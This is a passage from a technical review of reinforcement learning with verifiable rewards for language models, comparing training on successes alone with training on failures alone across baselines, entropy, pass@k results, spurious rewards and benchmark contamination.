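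The gap is therefore a random walk. It moves in large steps when A and B are about equally likely and mostly in tiny ones when one of them dominates, so the model tends to stay near the extremes. With small steps, the model eventually puts 99% of its probability on one correct response. The standard formula for a fair game gives about a 59% chance that this response is A and about a 41% chance that it is B. At a step size of 0.1 this takes about 5,800 draws on average, and doubling the step size cuts that number to about a quarter. This noise can destroy variety, but whether it does so within a real run depends on how far each update moves the logits.

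NSR is noisy in the same way, but among wrong answers. If every response to a problem is wrong, the expected gradient is again zero, but NSR still penalises whichever responses the model samples. The gap between two wrong answers follows a random walk with the same average step and the same variance, so NSR can concentrate the model's probability on a single wrong answer.

NSR adds no such noise to the balance between correct answers. A's logit rises by A's probability and B's by B's probability, whichever wrong answer NSR samples. PSR likewise lowers the logit of every wrong answer by that answer's probability, whichever correct answer it samples. PSR's noise matters more as the model improves, because more of the model's samples are correct and there is less left to learn from them. NSR's noise is worst on problems the model never solves. GRPO avoids both extremes because its advantages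 are zero when a group's rollouts all succeed or all fail.

The noise also affects entropy. In the three-answer example, a step of size 1 lowers entropy by an average of 0.087 under PSR and 0.056 under NSR. A step of size 0.1 lowers it by an average of 0.0035 and 0.0033, respectively. These averages count draws that a method ignores as no change. The difference nearly vanishes for small steps, as it must if the expected gradients are equal.

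### The difference as a choice of baseline

PSR gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Subtracting 1 from both gives 0 and −1, which are the rewards in NSR. The choice between the two is therefore a choice of baseline. With a baseline $b$, a success gets a weight of $1-b$ and a failure a weight of $-b$. Other common methods fit the same scheme:

| Method | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Baseline |
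|---|---|---|---|
| PSR | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5, with steps twice as large |
| Group mean, before dividing by the standard deviation | 1 − success rate | −(success rate) | the success rate |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.1 | −1 | 0.91, with steps 1.1 times as large |
| NSR | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE trains on both successful and failed rollouts but scales down the reward for successes. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, it acts more like PSR on problems the model rarely solves and more like NSR on problems it usually solves.

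*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) restates for language models the condition that a baseline must not depend on the sampled response. The constants 0 and 1 meet this condition. GRPO's group mean does not quite meet it, because it includes the response's own reward, but the only effect is to multiply the update by $(G-1)/G$.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that baselines do more than reduce the variance of the updates, which is the purpose textbooks give for them. They studied bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. The three options gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner began with a strong preference for the worst one. They calculated the baseline with the lowest variance, then added 0.5 to it or subtracted 0.5 from it. The two resulting baselines give the updates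 the same variance, so variance cannot explain any difference in the results.

With the lower baseline, the learner quickly settled on one option, and in some of the 15 runs this was the one that paid 0.7 rather than the best one. With the higher baseline, every run ended at the best option, though progress could be slower. Chung and colleagues call the first pattern "committal" and the second "non-committal". Most rewards exceed a low baseline, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done. When the baseline is high, most rewards fall below it and the learner shifts towards other options.

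Chung and colleagues ran a two-option test with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so even the option with reward 0 got a positive weight. Between 5% and 22% of 100 runs settled on that option, with more doing so at larger step sizes. They also tested a simulated grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Entropy tended to fall faster with lower baselines, and with the lowest baseline the learner reached no goal. Learners with higher baselines got better returns but did not fully converge to the best route.

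Unlike the learners in these cases, PSR never reinforces a wrong answer, because its baseline is 0 and a failed response earns 0. It can still commit to one correct answer among several. PSR also uses the ordinary policy gradient, while Chung and colleagues proved their convergence failures for the natural policy gradient. In a bandit, the natural gradient divides the push on the sampled option's logit by that option's probability. For the ordinary gradient, they proved that the learner converges to the better of two options, though in their experiments it could stay near the worse one for a long time when the baseline was negative.

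*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) defines a committal rate, which measures how quickly the probability of all other options shrinks if the learner samples the same option forever. The rate is the largest power $\alpha$ for which $t^{\alpha}(1-\pi_t)$ stays bounded as the number of steps $t$ grows, where $1-\pi_t$ is the probability left for the other options. If the sampled option is a correct answer, PSR with the ordinary gradient shrinks this remaining probability roughly in proportion to $1/t$, so its committal rate is 1. NSR does not update on a correct answer, so its rate is 0. With the natural gradient, the remaining probability shrinks exponentially and the rate is infinite. PSR with the ordinary gradient is therefore more committal than NSR, but far less committal than the natural-gradient algorithm for which Chung and colleagues proved failures.

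*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) gives a later result for bandits, which assumes a single best option and a baseline equal to the learner's current expected reward. Under these assumptions, every sample after some point makes the best option more likely. Without the baseline, the best option repeatedly loses probability if any rival earns a positive reward, although the learner still converges to it eventually. Neither guarantee applies to a problem with several correct responses, because the checker gives each of them the same reward and so there is no single best option. Nothing then pushes PSR back towards B after it has drifted towards A.

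### Baseline theory for language models

*CoRPO* (2025) introduces the language-model literature to the idea that baselines mainly control how aggressive updates are. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a training method on a related idea. They choose a threshold for the success rate. On problems below it, they use a baseline of 0 and train only on the rare successes. On problems above it, they use a baseline of 1 and train only on the remaining failures. They argue that a higher baseline always increases the entropy change from one step, so switching baselines this way limits entropy growth on hard problems and entropy loss on easy ones.

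Their proof conflicts with the equality of the exact gradients. It uses a logit change proportional to $\pi_v(r_v - b)$, but the expected softmax update also subtracts the average advantage:

$$\Delta z_v \propto \pi_v\big((r_v - b) - (P - b)\big) = \pi_v(r_v - P)$$

The baseline cancels out in the full calculation of the entropy change. In the three-answer example, that calculation gives a change of −0.029 per unit of step size whether the baseline is 0 or 1, whereas the formula in the proof gives −0.061 with a baseline of 0 and −0.016 with a baseline of 1.

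The method may still work despite the missing term. Wu and colleagues report higher pass@1 and comparable pass@16 when they add the method to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. They also found that responses with negative advantages drove most of the early rise in entropy in a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base. Sampling noise, clipping and reuse of old rollouts could all make the baseline matter in such a run. But the proof does not establish that training on failures raises entropy more than training on successes does.

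### What else breaks the equality

Most training runs make several updates on each batch, and Zhu and colleagues' settings allow four. After the first update, the rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so a baseline can affect even the expected update. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a constant to every advantage then shifts entropy, and that whether entropy rises or falls depends on whether the sampling distribution is sharper or flatter than the model's own. Importance ratios correct part of this mismatch, but clipping interferes with the correction.

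Clipping also affects the two methods differently, because its upper limit applies to PSR and its lower limit to NSR. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of the two limits from the effect of the reward. They found that clipping updates with negative advantages raises entropy, while clipping those with positive advantages lowers it. This would widen the gap in entropy between NSR and PSR. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that unlikely tokens dominate when the rollouts are fresh, but after many updates on the same rollouts, clipping removes so many of them that likely tokens dominate instead.

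Adam's rescaling can separate the two methods as well. It divides each parameter's average gradient by a typical size, and PSR and NSR share the average but not the typical size. If each logit in the three-answer example were its own parameter and every update used one sample, dividing the average by the root mean square would give these changes for a step size of 1:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
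| Exact gradient, either method | +0.15 | +0.06 | −0.21 |
| PSR with Adam's rescaling | +0.36 | +0.16 | −0.84 |
| NSR with Adam's rescaling | +0.55 | +0.55 | −0.55 |

With this rescaling, NSR raises the logits of A and B equally and so preserves the ratio of their probabilities, while PSR still favours A. These numbers do not carry over directly to a language model, where parameters affect many logits, but they show that an optimiser can make the two methods differ even when their average gradients are identical.

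Averaging the loss over each response's tokens, as Zhu and colleagues do, changes the objective. If failed responses were ten times as long as correct ones, the expected PSR update in the three-answer example would be ten times as large as the NSR update. If A and B had different lengths, the direction of the PSR update would change too.

PSR and NSR each discard the responses that the other uses, so both train on fewer samples per batch than PPO and GRPO do, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The equality still holds if the software divides by the number of all rollouts, but dividing by only the number kept would multiply the expected update in the three-answer example by 1/0.7 for PSR and by 1/0.3 for NSR. NSR's steps would then stay large even when failures became rare, as long as a batch still contained some.

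Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing the equality in a language model. They trained on science problems using baselines of 0, 1 and GRPO's usual group mean. They removed the length term and kept every update strictly on-policy, which largely eliminates the effects of clipping and outdated rollouts. With either 8 or 1,024 training problems, all three versions reached similar pass@1 and levelled off in similar ways.

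The equality predicts this result for accuracy, but the comparison does not cover pass@k at large $k$, where Zhu and colleagues found the largest differences. Rahman and colleagues mention this omission and the different subject matter as possible reasons for the contrast. They also kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts before training. This excluded problems it always or never solved, for which one method's updates would initially have been pure noise.

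They removed several departures from the exact gradient at once, so their result cannot show which one matters most. Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping on entropy in PPO- and GRPO-style training, but they did not compare PSR with NSR. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods while changing the batch size, the optimiser, the length term and the number of kept samples one at a time. Sampling noise is a well-understood reason for PSR to lose variety faster than NSR, but without such a comparison, its share of the measured difference is unknown.

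## Training on failures alone: the main experiment

Sampling noise, clipping, the optimiser and response length can each make training on failures differ from training on successes, but the theory does not predict how big the difference will be in a real model. Zhu and colleagues made the main measurement by training copies of the same model on failures alone, on successes alone, and with PPO and GRPO, which use both.

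### Models, training and tests

Zhu and colleagues ran the comparison on two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 7 billion parameters and specialises in mathematics. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion and can either reason at length before presenting a solution (thinking mode) or start on the solution at once (non-thinking mode). The researchers trained and tested it in non-thinking mode. For the version of the paper presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, they added a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

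Every run used the same 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, so about seven batches of 1,024 covered the whole set. With 8 rollouts per problem and an accuracy of 75%, PSR trains on 6,144 responses per batch and NSR on only 2,048.

Zhu and colleagues tested the models on the 5,000 test problems of MATH and on two American school competitions, AIME 2025 (30 problems) and AMC23 (40 problems). They sampled 256 responses per problem from each version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 64 from each version of Qwen3-4B. They then estimated pass@k with k set to each power of two up to the number of responses sampled per problem.

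### Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B

The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 256.

| Method | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

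NSR raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points without training on any correct solutions, and came within a point of PPO, the best of the four methods on that benchmark. PSR gained a little less on MATH but had the highest pass@1 on both competitions. On AMC23 it reached 62.6%, compared with 62.0% for PPO, 61.7% for GRPO, 60.9% for NSR and 41.0% for the base model. The four methods' pass@1 scores are therefore much closer to each other than to the base model's.

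With 256 attempts per problem, PSR left 8.8% of the 5,000 MATH problems unsolved, compared with 3.1% for the base model. PSR therefore solved about 285 fewer problems than the base model. GRPO solved about 70 fewer and PPO about 30 fewer, while NSR solved as many as the base model. On AMC23, the base model and NSR each solved all 40 problems, GRPO and PPO each solved 39, and PSR solved 37.

PSR's disadvantage also appears with far fewer attempts. Zhu and colleagues write that PSR falls below the base model beyond 8 attempts, but the crossing point varies by benchmark. On MATH the base model is already ahead at 4 attempts, with 83.7% to PSR's 81.6%, and on AMC23 it is ahead at 8. On AIME the two stay within a point of each other from 8 attempts to 128.

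Zhu and colleagues' abstract overstates the results by saying that NSR improves on the base model at every $k$ up to 256. On MATH, NSR's lead shrinks to 0.1 points at 64 attempts and disappears at 128. On AMC23 it disappears at 256, where the base model has a perfect score and so can't be beaten. AIME is the only benchmark where NSR solves more problems than the base model with 256 attempts.

### How far to trust pass@256

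That AIME lead is small when counted in problems. Of the 30 problems, NSR solved 16, GRPO 15, the base model 14, and PPO and PSR 13 each.

Pass@256 is also the noisiest score in the comparison. With 256 samples per problem, there is only one possible set of 256, so the usual estimator has nothing to average over. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it in about 23% of tests of 256 attempts, so testing the same model twice could give different scores.

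The AIME scores include many such close calls. The base model's score rises from 36.6% at 128 attempts to 46.7% at 256. In pass@k, a problem with many correct responses contributes almost the same amount at 128 as at 256, so a rise this large must come from problems with very few correct responses. It implies that at least 5 of the 14 problems the base model solved had three or fewer correct responses out of 256. Some of these responses may have been lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the checker doesn't assess the reasoning.

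Scores at 64 attempts are steadier because they average over a huge number of possible sets of 64 responses, and a problem with a single correct response counts as only a quarter of a solved problem. NSR still leads on AIME with 40.2%, followed by GRPO at 37.3%, PPO at 33.8%, PSR at 30.9% and the base model at 30.8%. Its lead amounts to nearly three problems over the base model and about one over GRPO. NSR's lead over the base model is therefore less likely to be due to a lucky draw at 256 attempts, though GRPO could still have beaten NSR on a different set of 30 problems.

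Zhu and colleagues report one score per method and don't show how scores vary across repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence that one method is better. PSR's loss of 5.7 points on MATH is far too large to come from the choice of problems or the sampling of answers. It is the firmest result at 256 attempts, but it is better evidence that training on successes alone does harm than that training on failures has any special benefit.

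### Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode

Qwen3-4B already solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues used it to test which methods would bring out that ability in non-thinking mode.

NSR reached 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64, and GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Thinking mode without this training scores 94.5% and 97.8%, so both methods brought the model to about that level. PSR did not improve the model and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Since GRPO did as well as NSR, this result supports using penalties more strongly than it supports training on penalties alone.

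Zhu and colleagues explain PSR's failure by its tendency to reinforce whatever the model already does most often, which in non-thinking mode would be a short answer. But the exact gradients of PSR and NSR are equal, so a full explanation must also account for why they differ in practice. Response length may be one reason. The loss Zhu and colleagues use averages over each response's tokens, so each token carries more weight in a short response than in a long one. PSR therefore favours short solutions, while NSR favours long responses because it penalises each token most in short failures.

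Two later comparisons fit this explanation. Tang and colleagues found that responses got shorter under PSR and longer under NSR, and *EAPO* (2026) found the same when it repeated the comparison on open-ended question answering. Tang and colleagues explain the result differently. They say that rewarding the most efficient route to a correct answer implicitly penalises extra steps, while suppressing errors does not push the model to be brief. Removing the length average from the loss would help to tell the two explanations apart, but Zhu and colleagues did not try this.

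### Entropy and success during training

Zhu and colleagues tracked the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test problems during training. Entropy fell quickly and by a large amount under PSR, but stayed close to the base model's level throughout under NSR. PPO and GRPO fell between the two, with entropy declining gradually, though it recovered slightly late in training under PPO. Zhu and colleagues suggest that PPO's value model may explain this recovery, because it can give different tokens different advantages.

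Tang and colleagues report the same contrast, as does *EAPO*, so it is one of the better-replicated findings about failure-only training. *EntroPIC* (2025) offers a proof that, if rewards are binary and the expected advantage is zero, training on successes alone lowers entropy and training on failures alone raises it. This cannot be true in general for the exact update, because the expected updates from successes and from failures point in the same direction, so small steps move entropy the same way in both cases. Zhu and colleagues' curves also don't show the predicted rise, as NSR mostly kept entropy steady.

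They also recorded the share of correct rollouts in each training batch and the share of problems with all eight rollouts correct. PSR raised both quickly and had the highest share of fully solved problems. Its test accuracy when the model always picked the most likely token also rose fast but soon levelled off, and the other methods overtook it. Under NSR, both shares rose steadily but stayed lower than under the other methods.

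Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that NSR avoids overconfidence, and it fits the pass@k curves. A model that solves a problem on 99% of attempts gets all eight rollouts right 92% of the time, while one that solves it on 90% does so only 43% of the time. Both models are practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so the difference is irrelevant to pass@256. But PSR keeps updating on such problems, and the updates can affect other problems through the shared parameters.

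However, the lower shares are not an advantage in themselves. They partly reflect the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Zhu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 during training. When testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they sampled at 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, a setting called top-p. At a temperature of 0.6, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04, and top-p then removes the third token.

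This sharpening can improve accuracy more when a model has high entropy. That could be why NSR nearly matched PPO at pass@1 in testing, despite having fewer correct rollouts in training. The same settings may also lower PSR's score at 256 attempts, because they narrow a distribution that training has already narrowed. A higher temperature might recover some of the lost problems.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

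*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the pattern seen in the PPO, GRPO and PSR results. It compared models trained by RLVR with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS.

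They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. Training increased the number of problems that the model solved almost every time, but also the number that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, although this check covered only two problems.

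Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On AIME 2024, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. The programming results also suggest that guessing doesn't explain the base models' scores, since a guess is unlikely to pass every unit test.

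Yue and colleagues also tested whether low entropy caused the loss in pass@k. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. This also limits how much we can expect a higher temperature to help PSR, although they did not test a model trained on successes alone.

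Zhu and colleagues trained PPO and GRPO with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but left it out of PSR and NSR, which performed better without it. They argue that such a small penalty often has a negligible effect, but they report no PPO or GRPO runs without it. When Yue and colleagues added a KL term with the same coefficient to GRPO, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell a lot, so the penalty may have affected how NSR compares with PPO and GRPO.

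Some of NSR's lead over PPO and GRPO at large $k$ may therefore come from the missing KL penalty. The penalty cannot explain the difference between NSR and PSR, since neither used one. It also doesn't explain why trained models generally fall behind their base models, since Yue and colleagues ran six algorithms without a KL term and performance at large $k$ still suffered. Pass@1 on their training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over one run while pass@256 kept falling. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still did better.

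NSR is a partial exception to this pattern. It kept the base model's coverage on MATH and AMC23 while making single attempts much more accurate. But equal coverage does not show that the trained model can still solve every problem the base model could, because it may have lost some problems and gained as many others. Zhu and colleagues describe NSR as refining what the model already knows, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

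### The dispute in 2026

Later papers mostly accept that pass@k at large $k$ often falls in ordinary RLVR runs, but they disagree over whether this means that reinforcement learning cannot extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved". It describes a tentative consensus that training mainly sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

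The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a base model would produce any solution given enough attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from about 0.3% to 92%. This could be described as a new ability or as a very rare one made more common. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that enough random attempts would solve any problem, but they base their argument on the fact that base models succeed within practical budgets of 128 to 1,024 attempts.

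The length of training may also matter. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training concentrates on solutions the model already favours and can narrow the range of problems it solves, while prolonged training can shift probability towards rarer solutions and widen that range. If so, both sides have measured real effects at different stages of training.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the decline to continued training on problems that the model already solves. In one experiment, some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR. A little of this would happen without training, because the base model would sometimes solve a problem on a second test after missing it on the first.

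Another experiment in the same work, which does not depend on selecting problems in this way, restricted updates to problems with 0, 1, 4 or 8 successes in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on those with more successes could make it keep falling. This suggests a reason for Zhu and colleagues' results, since PSR trains heavily on problems with eight successes out of eight, where the drop in pass@256 appears to come from, and NSR skips them.

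Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, predicts that models mainly lose the ability to solve problems where the base model succeeds on between about 0.2% and 10% of attempts. That is often enough to find a solution in 256 tries but too rarely for training to reinforce it reliably. If the success rate is 1%, all eight rollouts in a GRPO group fail 92% of the time, and the group then provides no signal. Updates from easier problems also change the shared parameters, which can make the rare solution even rarer.

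Zhou's experiments with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B were consistent with this prediction across three training runs. He sorted the problems with one set of samples and scored the base model with another, so chance successes could not inflate its score on the problems he picked. He then applied a KL penalty only to problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and used ordinary GRPO on the rest. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large $k$ compared with ordinary GRPO. Yue and colleagues had found that a KL penalty on every problem lowered pass@k at large $k$, so which problems the penalty applies to may matter as much as its size.

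*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR learns nothing from problems with no correct rollouts, and that the model needs some outside structure before rewards become informative. Unlike GRPO, NSR does get a signal from such problems, but on the hardest ones the alternatives it makes more likely may also be wrong.

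## Results on other models, longer runs and other tasks

When Zhu and colleagues continued NSR for hundreds of gradient steps, performance declined noticeably. Their training set supplies about seven batches per pass and their settings allow four updates per batch, so 200 updates amount to about seven passes through the problems, which is not an unusually long run. Weighted-REINFORCE, which also trains on successes but at a tenth of the weight, did not show this decline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using NSR as a warm-up before ordinary training.

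Their explanation is that NSR may not protect the model's prior knowledge well enough over a long run. A penalty barely changes the probability of a token the model is confident in, but small changes can add up. But the exact gradient of NSR is the same as that of PSR, so following it would keep raising accuracy on the training problems. The decline must therefore come from something the exact gradient leaves out, such as sampling noise, clipping or overfitting to a small set of problems.

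### Three models trained on one kind of sample

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models, with DAPO as the method that uses both successes and failures. The first was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used. The second, Qwen3-8B-Base, is a general model that had only been pretrained. The third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned to reason at length by imitating solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

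| Model | PSR alone | NSR alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward rose, but less than under DAPO | Reward rose, but less than under DAPO; pass@32 was about the same as DAPO's |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess | Reward fluctuated without steady progress, and some outputs became garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse, but accuracy on test problems stayed above PSR's |

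On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues found that NSR only equalled DAPO at 32 attempts, which they present as a limit on the claim that NSR extends what a model can solve. This differs little from the result of Zhu and colleagues, who found only a small advantage for NSR at 32 attempts. On AIME 2025, their NSR model solved 34.6% of problems and their GRPO model 32.8%, a difference of about half a problem. The main disagreement is about the other two models, on which NSR did not produce steady gains.

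Tang and colleagues also tracked accuracy on individual problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, counting a change of more than 10 percentage points as an improvement or a deterioration. Under both PSR and NSR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on more problems than it deteriorated on. Qwen3-8B-Base got worse at most problems under PSR, while under NSR its accuracy on most problems stayed below 10%. The distilled model deteriorated on many problems under both methods.

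Under PSR, Qwen3-8B-Base wrote shorter and shorter responses until it gave only a final answer. PSR reinforces lucky guesses along with worked solutions, and it never penalises wrong guesses. If reasoning succeeds more often than guessing, the exact gradient still favours reasoning, but PSR's sampling noise can commit the model to whatever happened to succeed early.

NSR led the same model to produce nonsense. Tang and colleagues attribute this to NSR repeatedly moving probability from likely tokens to others, some of them irrelevant. The softmax calculation suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because penalising rare tokens has the opposite effect and can cancel it out. For the model to drift steadily towards nonsense, something has to upset that balance. Clipping may do so, since Park and colleagues found that clipping updates that have negative advantages raises entropy.

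Even a small drift can be harmful when responses are long. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being irrelevant, 63% of 1,000-token responses and 98% of 4,000-token responses will contain at least one irrelevant token. NSR makes responses longer and more varied, so there are more chances for an irrelevant token to appear.

The length average in Zhu and colleagues' loss may not be the only reason that PSR shortens responses and NSR lengthens them. Tang and colleagues saw the same changes in length. If they used DAPO's loss for their PSR and NSR runs too, the changes must have another cause, because DAPO weights all tokens equally, however long the response.

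### Measuring "sharpening" and "discovery"

Greater variety could mean new reasoning or just new wording. Tang and colleagues tried to measure the variety by breaking responses into sequences of three or four consecutive tokens. "Sharpening" is the share of these sequences that had appeared in an earlier correct response, and "discovery" is the share that had never appeared before. Sharpening was highest under PSR, lower under DAPO and lowest under NSR, while discovery followed the reverse order. As training went on, sharpening rose and discovery fell.

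These measures show that models trained with NSR repeat themselves less, but not that they find better ways to solve problems. A garbled sentence would score very high on discovery, as would a familiar method described in new words. The sharpening score also depends on how many correct responses a model has already produced. A model that succeeds more often has more text to match, so it can score higher even if its responses are no more alike. Checking whether the new runs of tokens appear in correct solutions would make the discovery score more informative.

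### Differences in the training set-up

The two groups trained differently enough that the choice of model may not be the only reason for their disagreement.

| Setting | Zhu and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | MATH | DAPO-Math |
| Problems per batch | 1,024 | 512 |
| Problems per update | 256 | 32 |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 16 |
| Rollouts per problem | 8 | 8 |
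| Entropy bonus | 0.0001 | None |

Tang and colleagues ran 300 training steps of 16 updates each, or 4,800 updates in total. Zhu and colleagues saw NSR decline after only hundreds of updates. A model that improved for the first few hundred updates and then deteriorated would be consistent with both papers.

Each of these updates also used an eighth as many problems, which makes the sampling noise about 2.8 times as large. Each batch supplied 16 updates, so the last used rollouts from a model 15 updates out of date, compared with three in Zhu and colleagues' runs. Clipping could therefore interfere more. Tang and colleagues also found that training on failures widened the gap between the token probabilities computed by the rollout software and those computed by the training software.

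None of these differences explains why Qwen2.5-Math-7B coped better than the other two models, since Tang and colleagues used the same batch settings for all three. They limited its context to 4,096 tokens, compared with 16,384 for the other two, so its responses had less room to go wrong. They also point out that it had been trained on a lot of reasoning data before reinforcement learning. Running NSR on all three models with fewer updates per batch would help to separate the effect of the model from that of the training settings.

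### Qwen models can improve under meaningless rewards

There is reason to be suspicious of surprising results on Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random and even incorrect rewards could improve a Qwen model's mathematics, but not a Llama model's. If a Qwen model can improve with random rewards, then an improvement under NSR does not prove that it learned from its failures.

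The improvement under random rewards is odd because a reward that does not depend on the response gives an expected update of zero. Any consistent gain must therefore come from clipping, the optimiser or some other departure from the exact gradient. Training might then bring out something the model could already do, such as presenting its answer in the expected format.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, provide the control that the main experiment lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with correct, random and incorrect rewards, and with PSR and NSR. They used one set of training problems for mathematics and another for logic, the latter from a puzzle collection called SynLogic. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 MATH problems and on SynLogic's test puzzles.

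| Training | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Incorrect rewards | 57.0 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 |
| NSR | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| PSR | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| DAPO | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |

Random rewards raised Qwen's MATH score by 16.7 points, and NSR raised it by 27.9. So a meaningless reward can produce a gain about 60% as large as NSR's. Rewarding correct formatting, without checking the answer, raised the score to 55.3%. But NSR still beat random rewards by 11 points, which is hard to explain unless the model learned something from the checker's verdicts.

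The confound also matters less when comparing methods with each other than when comparing them with the base model. Random rewards may raise every method's score, but they do not explain why PSR lost so much coverage at 256 attempts in Zhu and colleagues' experiment while NSR kept it.

### Is memorisation the explanation?

Another team, also led by a researcher named Wu, attributed the effect of random rewards to contamination, meaning that Qwen's pretraining data included benchmark problems. They tested for this by giving each model the first part of a problem and checking whether it could reproduce the rest word for word. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH problems and 33.7% of the AMC23 problems. Llama completed 3.8% of the MATH problems and none of the AMC23 problems.

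This is good evidence that Qwen had seen some of the benchmarks, but Wu and colleagues argue that this exposure doesn't explain why random rewards work. On Operation, a set of problems from the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench, neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of the truncated problems. Random rewards still raised Qwen's accuracy there from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. They propose that the effect depends on "model-task alignment", meaning that the model can already solve many of the problems if it gets several attempts.

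Llama's gain on Operation may come mostly from formatting, because a reward for format alone brought its score to 68.8%. The same reward brought Qwen to only 37.2%, so formatting explains less of the effect for that model. The results do not fit alignment perfectly either, because random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic from 1.5% to 10.2%, even though Wu and colleagues class this as a task on which Qwen is weak.

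Memorisation is also unlikely to explain all of NSR's gains in the main experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in 2024, before the AIME 2025 competition, and NSR still improved its pass@1 on those problems. The improvement could still be of the kind that random rewards can produce, since Zhu and colleagues did not run a control with random rewards.

### Llama

Zhu and colleagues' claim that NSR improves on the base model at every $k$ was already overstated for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they extend it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but give no separate figures for that model.

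In independent runs by Wu and colleagues on the same Llama model, NSR raised the score from 32.5% to 36.9% on MATH, from 20.2% to 24.7% on AMC23 and from 3.3% to 7.9% on AIME 2024. On all three, NSR did at least as well as PSR and either beat DAPO or came within 2 points of it.

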